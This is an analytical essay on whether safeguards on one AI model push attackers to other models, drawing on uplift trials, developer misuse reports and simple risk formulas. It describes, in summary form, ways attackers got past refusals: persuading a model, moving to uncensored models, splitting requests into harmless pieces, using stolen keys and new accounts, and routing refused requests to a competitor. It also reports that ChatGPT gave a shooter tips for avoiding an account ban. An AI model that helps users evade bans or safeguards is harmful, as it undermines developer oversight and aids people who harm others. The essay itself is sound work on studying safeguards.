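In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The 12 who used Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than the six who had only the internet. The Claude users' procedures still averaged 4.3 errors that would each have ruined the attempt, and nobody wrote a complete procedure. Anthropic does not say the groups were randomly assigned. Results from groups this small are also erratic. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 of these errors, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5, although the Opus 4.6 group had fewer days to finish.

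In a later exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with AI specialists and asked them to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered disease. They took 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5. Expert graders estimated that the same work would take 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. At eight hours a day, the average is about 36 times as long. But nobody did the task without AI, so the comparison rests on the graders' judgement.

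Anthropic reported that when it repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. If they were right, working without it would have stopped them, not just slowed them down. Most of the biologists were working outside their specialism, yet the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the specialists'. This suggests that the model provided some of the help a specialist colleague would have given. Without AI, a general biologist might have to recruit a specialist, who could refuse or go to the police.

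It isn't settled whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Novices seemed to gain more in the hacking trial, but the difference could be due to chance. In contrast, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that experienced teams in a hacking contest gained from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that had it may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's testers noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, which is one reason expertise might help.

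*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much AI helps attackers in nine kinds of cyberattack, compared with using little or no AI. It found no consistent pattern of greater uplift for either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. The estimates summarise the opinions of experts and of language models playing the part of experts.

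The group with the larger relative uplift may be the less dangerous one. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of carrying out a serious attack from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, and an expert's from 5 to 10 per cent. The novice's chance rises tenfold while the expert's only doubles, but the expert gains 5 percentage points and the novice gains 0.09. It would take about 56 such novices to add as much risk as one expert. There are far more novices than experts, though nobody knows how many of either would attempt an attack.

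Forecasters also expect real-world risk to rise more slowly than success in a laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift. This makes sense if some outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who don't need AI.

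### Aum Shinrikyo

The trials measure how people perform an assigned task, but they don't show what an attacker does after failing. The best-known historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with plenty of money, its own laboratories and several university-trained scientists. From 1990 it tried to make biological weapons and attempted attacks with them, none of which is known to have killed anyone.

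The group also worked on chemical weapons, with more success. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues interviewed members of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier for a group like this to develop than biological ones.

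Aum's use of sarin is an example of substitution, but not of displacement by a safeguard. Nobody had blocked its biological programme, which failed because the work was too hard for the group. The biological and sarin programmes also overlapped, so Aum might have used sarin even if its biological weapons had worked. Sarin was not a simple fallback either, since making it took a large investment.

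The case suggests that delay can matter even to a group with trained scientists. Aum attacked the subway when its leaders expected a police raid, and the police searched its buildings two days later. If preparing the attack had taken a few months longer, the police might have arrived first.

### Does a simpler weapon kill fewer people?

Most terrorists never try anything as complex as Aum did. Bombs and guns account for the large majority of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database. In *Connections Can Be Toxic* (2012), Victor Asal, Gary Ackerman and Karl Rethemeyer found that terrorist organisations with more alliances were more likely to pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Allies may supply knowledge and materials, in which case well-connected groups would lose the least without AI. But groups with many allies may also be richer or more ambitious, and the study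 does not cover what a group does when it has to abandon such a weapon.

An attacker who falls back on a familiar weapon can still kill many people. The four suicide bombers who attacked London in July 2005 killed 52 people, about four times as many as died in the Tokyo subway attack. Biological weapons are more worrying because a successful attack might kill many more, so how much a fallback changes expected deaths depends on how likely the biological attack was to succeed.

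Imagine a complex attack that would kill 10,000 people if it worked, and a bombing with a 50 per cent chance of killing 20. The bombing's expected death toll is 10.

| Chance that the complex attack works | Expected deaths from the complex attack | Expected deaths if the attacker switches to bombing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 |

If AI would raise a complex attack's chance of success from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, refusing to help prevents at least 90 expected deaths, whether the attacker carries on alone or turns to bombing. But if AI would raise it only to 0.05 per cent, the complex attack has an expected toll of 5 deaths, and a refusal that leads the attacker to use a bomb instead doubles the toll to 10. An incompetent group is less dangerous while it wastes years on biology than a group with a bomb. Aum's biological attacks killed nobody, and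 if a safeguard had made the group give up on biology in 1990, it might have carried out its sarin attacks sooner.

Nobody has good estimates of the probabilities in this calculation. Terrorists have attempted too few biological attacks to show how often one would succeed, and none has come close to killing 10,000 people. It is also unclear how many people who give up on a complex weapon switch to a simpler one, and how many of those would have carried out the simpler attack anyway.

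## Do people who misuse AI switch models in practice?

Published misuse reports from AI developers and security companies describe attackers who changed models, returned to the same model under another account, or carried on without it. They cover individual cases in detail, so they are good evidence of what attackers can do but poor evidence of how often they do it.

### Several models at once

Some attackers use several models whether or not one of them refuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this as increasingly common. The people behind a probably Russian influence campaign used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other models that make videos. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and asked what more they could automate with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm that they then used DeepSeek this way. Google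 Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a group based in China that used Gemini "and other AI tools" to collect information about people in Pakistan and elsewhere.

Using several models counts as displacement only if a safeguard caused it, and there is often a simpler reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese studio with more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Claude wrote messages for over 4,700 invented people, a smaller model suggested replies for paid human staff, and a third model produced profile pictures. The studio apparently gave each model the job it did best. Because these jobs were complementary, losing Claude might have made the other two models less useful to the studio.

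An influence operation that OpenAI calls A2Z looks more like displacement. OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 and the following year linked the same people to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. They may have moved to Claude because they lost access to ChatGPT, but the order in which the companies caught them doesn't show which model they used first. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* treats the link as a sign that the group was using both.

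### What people do after a refusal

Cases in which a model has just refused someone are more informative. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The progress report covered five of the six themes in the original plan.

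The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but we can't be sure that another model replaced ChatGPT. The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also claimed that the province had 300 people working on such operations. A staff of that size could easily have carried out the plan the user had already drafted, even without AI.

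The campaign attracted almost no attention, and none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views. The posts from the user's unit usually did poorly, so this result should not be credited to the refusal. By the user's count, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150, or 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

Cisco's security research group, Talos, observed a switch between models more directly. For a study published in August 2026, its researchers collected records of conversations that AI tools had left on attackers' computers. One Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for weaknesses in small cryptocurrency apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused to help, and after spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, the attacker moved to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.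 The safeguard apparently only delayed the attacker, whose system copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users in at least one case.

Users may not have to switch models themselves, because a platform can do it for them. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. At least one project aimed to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The platform's developers had arranged for requests to go to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. The operator regained access to Claude within days of the ban. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so the platform was redirecting research rather than attacks, but a similar service could do the same for attackers.

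The clearest evidence of why people who misuse AI switch models comes from Anthropic's account of Zhipu, a company that sells its models as Z.ai outside China. Anthropic says Zhipu wanted to improve its own model's cyber abilities by distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but eventually gave up on Fable, whose safeguards had made this harder. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Anthropic has an interest in showing that Fable's safeguards work, but its account is specific.

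Some people accept less than they wanted when safeguards block them. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who had spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals. The researcher used only two of the company's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the weak models gave limited, mostly clerical help. In another case, a Russian-speaking operator asked Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Both cases would probably count as benign displacement.

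### Getting back to the same model

Companies that build products on Claude or ChatGPT connect to them with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer and determines who pays. Anthropic describes three groups of attackers who used stolen keys:

| Attacker | Use of stolen keys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking political activist | Ran a campaign on them for a month | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, including organisations linked to political parties |
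| Suspected associates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Used one key for about three weeks | Attacked further organisations, including a French retail chain |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Took keys from an AI company, then attacked about 30 more in four days | Tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed |

These cases show that attackers use stolen keys, but not that they do so because of safeguards. Anthropic lists three advantages of a stolen key: the thief can sell it, use computing power someone else pays for, and hide behind the owner's name. Only the last has much to do with safeguards. Attackers would steal keys to save money even if no company banned anyone, so counting every stolen key as displacement would exaggerate the effect of bans.

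Thieves also supply resellers, who sell access to people without their own accounts. This market is unreliable. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but Anthropic found that it was sending customers' requests to a different model and stealing the customers' login details. Fraud like this may deter some buyers, just as British police hoped their fake DDoS-for-hire sites would.

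Someone who seems to have left the mainstream models may still be using one. Criminals sell a service called Xanthorox as an independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Better safeguards on those models would therefore also affect Xanthorox's customers, which would be a diffusion of benefits. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, so someone who switched from Claude to Kimi could still have been using Claude.

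The simplest way to regain access after a ban is to open another account. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news used 29 Claude accounts, partly to avoid detection. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group of accounts.

The most serious case is the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people, five of them pupils at the local secondary school. In September the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT gave the attacker tips for avoiding "another account ban". This implies that OpenAI had already banned the attacker, who had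 come back, presumably with a second account.

The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the reporter was still trying to get answers from OpenAI. If the magazine's report is accurate, the attacker returned to the same model after the ban rather than switching to a competitor's. Even so, a lasting ban might not have prevented the attack, since people can carry out a shooting without an AI model.

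### Most attackers had no need to switch

Unlike the Spanish-speaking attacker, most of the attackers Talos studied got the help they wanted from the model they were already using, without any sophisticated method. Models that did resist sometimes did so too late. One person with little technical skill, who apparently controlled almost 2,000 hacked Android televisions, was using a model to build a tool for DDoS attacks. The model began to resist only after it had supplied the basic tool.

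This can be true even though OpenAI says its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", because OpenAI also found that attackers mostly asked for things that were harmless in themselves and probably used them for harm elsewhere. Anthropic saw the same pattern with an Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the developer sent the work in smaller pieces.

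Changing the request is also a form of displacement, and it takes less effort than switching models. This may explain why refusals don't always drive people away. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a Chinese hacking group used Gemini several days a week, even though Gemini refused its attempts to build anything that broke Google's rules. The group evidently found the permitted help useful.

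People have little reason to look for another model while the first one still helps them, so the small number of recorded switches is a poor guide to what would happen if safeguards worked reliably. Two of the clearest switches, by the science platform and by Zhipu, involved some of Anthropic's strictest safeguards. This is consistent with switching becoming more common as safeguards improve, but two cases that Anthropic chose to publish are not enough to establish a trend.

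### Why was there no misuse on the strongest models?

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable and most heavily safeguarded models. All the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. The only misuse of any kind on Fable or Mythos in its report was one case of distillation.

This could be displacement within a single company, in which attackers avoid the best-protected model and use a weaker one. There are at least four other explanations, and Anthropic or outsiders could test each one.

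| Explanation | What else we should see |
|---|---|
| Attackers moved to weaker Claude models | The same people make similar requests on Fable first and on weaker models afterwards |
| Attackers gave up or left Anthropic | Requests on Fable that end in refusal, with nothing from the same people afterwards |
| The strongest models came out too late | Misuse of them appears as the months pass |
| The strongest models cost too much | People with stolen keys, who don't pay, misuse them more than others do |
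| Anthropic failed to detect the misuse | Victims or outside investigators trace attacks to these models |

Zhipu's behaviour and the bird flu case both support the first explanation, although neither was a cyberattack. Zhipu tried Fable before moving to an older Claude model. Anthropic doesn't describe the bird flu researcher trying a stronger model first, so that person may have started with a weak one.

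Timing could explain much of the pattern. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers misuse of Claude up to March 2026. Anthropic had not opened Mythos Preview to the wider public by then, so few attackers could have misused it, however good or bad its safeguards were.

Fable was publicly available by July 2026, when FAR.AI published its tests of the model, but it may have been unavailable for most of the nine months that Anthropic's report covers. If it was available for two of those months, and a tenth of attackers would have chosen it during that time, about 2 per cent of cases would involve Fable, assuming cases were spread evenly over the period. Anthropic describes roughly three dozen cases, excluding distillation. With 36 cases, there would be a 45 per cent chance that none involved Fable, even if its safeguards had no effect.

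Price may have put off some attackers, but it is a less likely reason for those who used stolen keys.

Anthropic may have failed to detect misuse of Fable, and this explanation is harder to rule out. If Fable's filters fail to recognise a harmful request, Anthropic's monitoring may miss it for the same reason. Anyone who can get past the strictest safeguards is also likely to be good at avoiding detection. And Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so it might have left out a routine scam on Fable even if it had noticed one.

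Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by checking its own records to see whether people whom Fable refused made similar requests to Opus or Sonnet in the following weeks. Without that comparison, the absence of known misuse on Fable could mean that safeguards prevent attacks, move them elsewhere, or make little difference.

### The attackers nobody sees

Case reports leave out the people who gave up. Suppose a company's safeguard blocks 100 people who would otherwise have attacked someone. Eighty give up, and 20 carry out their attacks with another company's model, so the displacement ratio is 0.2. If the first company later learns about three of the 20 and reports on them, every attacker in the report will have switched models, and a reader might conclude that the safeguard achieved nothing.

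The company can't correct this by looking at the other 97, because its records show only that they stopped after a refusal, not whether they gave up or switched models.

When companies do discover that a user has switched models, it is often by luck. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because the user came back to have a report edited. Anthropic could see how the science platform sent requests to other models partly because its developers had used Claude to write the code. A more careful attacker would have left no such record. Talos could follow its Spanish-speaking attacker from one model to the next because it had records from the attacker's side, which only careless attackers leave behind.

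Axios reported that Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said his team gets "just a glimpse" of what attackers are doing when they use several models. Companies can see more if they share information. Anthropic found a political influence campaign in Kenya that was using Claude after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Nobody outside the companies can make these connections, because no public record links a person's accounts with different AI companies. By contrast, researchers who studied dark-web markets could follow customers through public Bitcoin records.

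Larger samples have similar gaps. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify the attacker's methods, which probably excludes most people who left after one or two refusals. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

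They interpret this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, and acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. But safeguards that drove away mainly lower-risk attackers would also raise the higher-risk share. If 33 out of 100 attackers are higher-risk and 41 of the other 67 leave, the higher-risk share rises to 56 per cent, although the number of higher-risk attackers hasn't changed. Guru and colleagues believe that the total number of attackers is growing, which makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their sample isn't enough to settle the question, because it leaves out many of the accounts that Anthropic banned.

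None of these reports estimates a displacement ratio. That would require knowing how many attacks a safeguard blocked and how many of those happened elsewhere. Companies can count refused requests and banned accounts, but neither matches the number of attacks or even attackers. One operator ran all 29 accounts in the Bangladesh operation, while a reseller that Anthropic investigated had more than a dozen customers on a single account.

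A company could at least measure displacement among its own models. If it added a filter to its best model for a random half of its users, it could compare how often the two halves made harmful requests to its weaker models. Any extra requests from the half with the filter would be displacement. The comparison would miss everyone who went to another company or to an open-weight model, so it would give only a lower limit on the full ratio.

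## How much risk does a safeguard on one model remove?

Nobody has measured how many refused attackers move to another model, but a simple formula shows how much the answer matters. Let b be the share of attempted attacks that a safeguard stops, and s the share of stopped attackers who try again with a substitute, such as another model, a stolen account or a manual. Let r be the expected harm of an attempt with the substitute, divided by the expected harm of an attempt with the original model. The safeguard then cuts expected harm by the fraction

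b(1 − s × r).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people attempt an attack with one model's help and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, so 10 succeed on average. A safeguard with b = 0.9 stops 90 of them, and one of the other 10 succeeds. If s = 0.8, 72 of the 90 switch. If r = 0.5, each of those 72 has a 5 per cent chance, so 3.6 succeed. The total falls from 10 to 4.6, a cut of 54 per cent. The developer sees only its own model, where successes fell by 90 per cent.

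The product s × r is the displacement ratio, weighted by harm. In the example, the safeguard prevents 9 successful attacks with the original model and 3.6 reappear elsewhere, a ratio of 0.4. Other values of s and r give very different results, even though the safeguard still stops 90 per cent of attempts:

| What stopped attackers do | s | r | Harm afterwards (10 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give up | 0 | – | 1.0 |
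| Most switch to something half as effective | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| All switch to something equally effective | 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Most switch to something twice as harmful | 0.8 | 2 | 15.4 |

The last row is malign displacement, as when a group gives up a nearly hopeless biological plot and plants a bomb instead.

With s = 0.8 and r = 0.5, even a perfect safeguard would reduce harm by only 60 per cent. Raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the reduction from 54 to 59 per cent. Keeping b at 0.9 and lowering r to 0.4, for instance by making the substitute safer, would increase it to 61 per cent.

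The three inputs also affect one another. A better substitute raises r and probably also s, because more people will think it worth trying. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, criticizes most AI risk models for treating their inputs as independent with little justification, and that criticism applies here too.

### Several equally good models

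Now suppose five models are equally capable, a fifth of the attackers start with each, and a safeguard stops every attempt on the model it protects. Anyone who can't find an unguarded model gives up. The table shows how many of the original 10 attacks still succeed.

| Models with safeguards | Attackers know every model | Half know, half never switch | Attackers never switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
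| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If attackers know about all five models and switch to any that lacks a safeguard, the first four safeguards prevent no attacks and the fifth prevents all ten. The fifth developer doesn't deserve all the credit, because its safeguard would have prevented nothing without the other four. If attackers never switch, each safeguard prevents two attacks. If some models had more attackers than others, each safeguard would prevent attacks in proportion to its model's share of attackers.

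Real safeguards are imperfect, so the last step is smaller. If each of the five safeguards independently stops 90 per cent of attackers, an attacker who tries all five has a 41 per cent chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). Harm would then fall from 10 to 4.1. It would fall to 1 only if the same tenth of attackers got past every safeguard.

The last weak model may also stay weak. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers could "shop around", because safeguards differ so much between companies and between fields such as biology and cyber. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that some developers will always release models without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse, and that some countries will let them. In that case the row with four safeguards continues to apply, and the benefit depends entirely on how many attackers never try another model.

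Studies of ordinary customers give mixed hints about how readily users switch to another provider's model. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11 per cent of business teams changed their AI provider in the past year, while 66 per cent moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. But the same paper found that businesses tend to add providers rather than replace them. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, commonly use several models at once.

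The 11 per cent is a poor estimate of s because a business that changes provider has to renegotiate contracts and retest its software, while a refused attacker only has to ask another model. Fradkin's finding is closer to the attacker's situation, since someone who already uses three models doesn't have to look for an alternative.

### How long does the benefit last?

If open-weight models catch up after L months, a safeguard on the original model provides about L months of protection against misuse of that capability. Suppose the 100 attempts are spread evenly over a year and an equally good open-weight model comes out after six months. Until then, the safeguard cuts harm by 54 per cent. Afterwards, r is 1 and the cut shrinks to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8), or 18 per cent. Over the year, successful attacks fall from 10 to 6.4. The remaining cut comes from people who don't switch even to an equally good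 model, and it disappears if everyone switches.

Developers can renew the benefit by protecting each new model as it comes out, which keeps attackers L months behind the best models. To see what that might be worth, take the UK AI Security Institute's figure that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, and assume that harm is proportional to performance. The second assumption is crude, because a small gain in ability can make the difference between a failed attack and a successful one. On these assumptions r is 2 to the power of −L/8:

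| Lag | r | Cut in harm (b = 0.9, s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.77 | 35% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 47% |
| 12 months | 0.35 | 65% |

The measured lags are about three months for overall ability and six to seven months for cyber, so the first two rows are the relevant ones. The percentage stays the same from year to year, but the harm keeps growing because attackers still reach every level of ability eventually.

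A delay can have a permanent benefit if defenders use it to fix flaws or build defences. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and fixing those flaws everywhere takes eight months. A safeguard that delays attackers by six months cuts the time they have to exploit the flaws from eight months to two. But if a defence against a new biological threat takes five years to build, the same delay shortens the dangerous period by only a tenth.

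### Novices and experts

The worked example treated all 100 attackers alike. Suppose instead that 80 are novices with a 2.5 per cent chance of success and 20 are experts with a 40 per cent chance, which still gives a total of 10 successes. The safeguard still stops 90 people and 72 still switch, but the experts are better at getting past it and lose less by switching.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
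| Attempts | 80 | 20 |
| Successes without the safeguard | 2 | 8 |
| Stopped | 75 | 15 |
| Switch | 57 | 15 |
| r | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Successes with the safeguard | 0.7 | 7.4 |
| Cut | 65% | 7.5% |

Successes fall from 10 to 8.1, a cut of 19 per cent. Yet the averages across all attackers are still 0.9 for b, 0.8 for s and about 0.5 for r. Putting those averages into the formula gives a cut of 54 per cent, almost three times the correct figure, because the experts cause most of the harm and the safeguard hardly affects them.

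There are some reasons to think novices do lose more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the main concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the expertise needed to run and modify the largest open-weight models concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. But it also notes that one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the result with many others, so this barrier may not stop novices for long.

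Whether experts cause most of the harm depends on the kind of attack and on how much AI helps attackers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try, and the chance that the virus spreads. The result is 0.15 per cent a year without much help from AI. This rises to about 1 per cent if AI enables another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 90 per cent range for the higher one is 0.15 to 13 per cent.

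Multiplying Righetti's central values for each group shows who is responsible for the risk. Without AI, biologists with laboratory doctorates account for about 70 per cent of it. With AI, their share drops to about a fifth, and people with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering account for about 60 per cent. (Righetti's table labels one row as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, but the totals fit better if it is the share who would not.)

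On these figures, a safeguard that stopped everyone except biologists with doctorates would remove about three-quarters of the risk, provided that nobody it stopped could get the same help elsewhere. This calculation extends Righetti's model and is not one of its findings, because the original estimates don't include safeguards. It suggests that a safeguard experts can easily evade may still be valuable if AI's main effect is to create new attackers.

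Righetti's model also shows the effect of changing how many people are willing to try, which the formula leaves out by fixing the number of attempts at 100. If 10 per cent of science graduates could make a virus, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of them were willing to try, deaths would stay below 33,000. If both were true, deaths would exceed 100,000. A safeguard that makes an attack harder may also put people off trying, in which case the formula underestimates the harm it prevents.

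### Which inputs are known?

| Input | What researchers have measured | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| b, share stopped | How often test requests get past safeguards | How many real attackers fail to get help from that model |
| s, share who switch | Customers of closed dark-web markets, and a few AI cases | How many refused AI users go elsewhere |
| r, effect of the substitute | Test scores, and uplift in a few trials | Success and harm in real attacks |
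| L, lag | Months until an open-weight model matches a score | Months until attackers put that ability to use |
| Number of attempts | Accounts that companies ban | How many people attempt serious attacks |

The best-measured input is b, but tests measure the share of requests blocked, while the formula uses the share of attackers stopped. If attempts are independent, a filter that blocks 90 per cent of them will stop only 35 per cent of people who try ten times. Banning accounts after the third attempt would raise that share to 73 per cent.

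Turning a test result into r also takes judgement. If the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters are right that a fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial corresponds to only a doubling of outbreak risk, then switching to a substitute that gives no uplift would cut laboratory performance to a fifth of its level with the original model, but would only halve the outbreak risk.

Measuring r against attackers who don't use AI will get harder. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt it in less obvious ways, so estimates of uplift may have to come from trials with recruited participants. For bioterrorism, Righetti thinks the evidence is strongest on how many people have the relevant training and how severe an epidemic could be, and weakest on how many people would turn to terrorism and whether their virus would work.

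There is too little evidence on s for the formula to give a reliable estimate. The safeguard cuts harm by 7 per cent if b is 0.5, s is 0.9 and r is 0.95, but by 89 per cent if the values are 0.95, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Each set of values is defensible for some kind of attack.

### Switching in published risk models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might make one for an AI assistant. It covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

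The developer first pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker. Experts estimate how long novices would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time with an unguarded assistant. If a novice needs k requests, makes Q of them a day and spends E(k) days getting past the safeguards, then

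p_post(k/Q + E(k)) = p_pre(k/Q),

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards. In other words, the novice gets just as far as before, but later.

Suppose a novice has 30 days, and an assistant without safeguards would give them a 1 per cent chance of success after 3 days and a 10 per cent chance after 30. If getting past the safeguards takes 27 of the 30 days, the novice's chance falls from 10 to 1 per cent, a cut of 90 per cent. But if another company's model would give the novice a 5 per cent chance, they would do better to switch, and the cut would be only 50 per cent. Even a search engine might give them a 2 per cent chance, which is better than spending 27 days getting past the safeguards.

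Clymer and colleagues rule out displacement by assuming that novices make the same requests to the guarded assistant as they would to an unguarded one, and only spend more time. Their safety case treats other AI models as tools that the red team may use to break the safeguards, but not as alternatives for a user who has been refused. A simple fix would be to assign each novice the highest of their chances of success from persisting with the guarded assistant, switching to another model, or working without AI.

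The omission matters less for the safety case itself, which is meant to show that one assistant doesn't add more than a certain amount of risk. A novice who leaves for a competitor does no further harm with that assistant. But it would be a mistake to read the fall from 10 to 1 per cent as the benefit to the public. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper, describes the combined test results as showing how much safeguards "slow down bad actors", which is accurate as long as those actors don't switch to another model.

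Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also simulate what happens if someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. Because attacks take time to prepare, the risk in their example takes three months to cross the developer's limit, which gives the developer time to fix the problem or restrict access. If someone else released an equally capable open-weight model, it would help attackers in much the same way, but the developer could not fix it or restrict access to it.

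At the opposite extreme, Murray and colleagues assume in their nine models of cyberattacks that attackers have full access to AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting past a hosted model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. In the formula, this means setting b to 0, or s and r both to 1, so no safeguard on a single AI model can change the result. They say they didn't account for safeguards blocking access because even the best AI models were still easy to jailbreak, and that this possibility will matter more as safeguards improve.

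They suggest adding, as a multiplier, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. The result would depend on whether that means access to one model or to any. If 10 per cent of attackers get past a safeguard and 80 per cent of the rest find an equally good substitute, the multiplier is 0.1 for access to the guarded model but 0.82 for access to any equally good model. Using 0.1 would leave out almost all the displacement.

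Murray and colleagues also estimate each kind of attack separately. A criminal who switches from ransomware to phishing would drop out of the ransomware estimate without entering the phishing one, so adding up the nine results would miss displacement between methods.

One survey on biological risk leaves out the problem of switching by assuming that no open-weight model is available. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median answer of 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4 per cent if safeguards were also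 in place.

The survey gives no estimate for a safeguard on one model. It suggests that a package of measures across the whole market would remove almost 90 per cent of the added risk. In that scenario, governments not only require safeguards on AI models but also ban open weights for the most capable ones. They also make companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material screen their customers and orders, which works whichever AI model an attacker has used.

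Realistic switching is hard to add to such models. Some of them are Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities. Influence in a standard network can run in only one direction, so the network can't directly represent an attacker who reacts to a safeguard and a developer who then reacts to the attacker. Jackson and colleagues list this among the limits of current methods, and conclude that existing practice can't yet quantify how well safeguards work.

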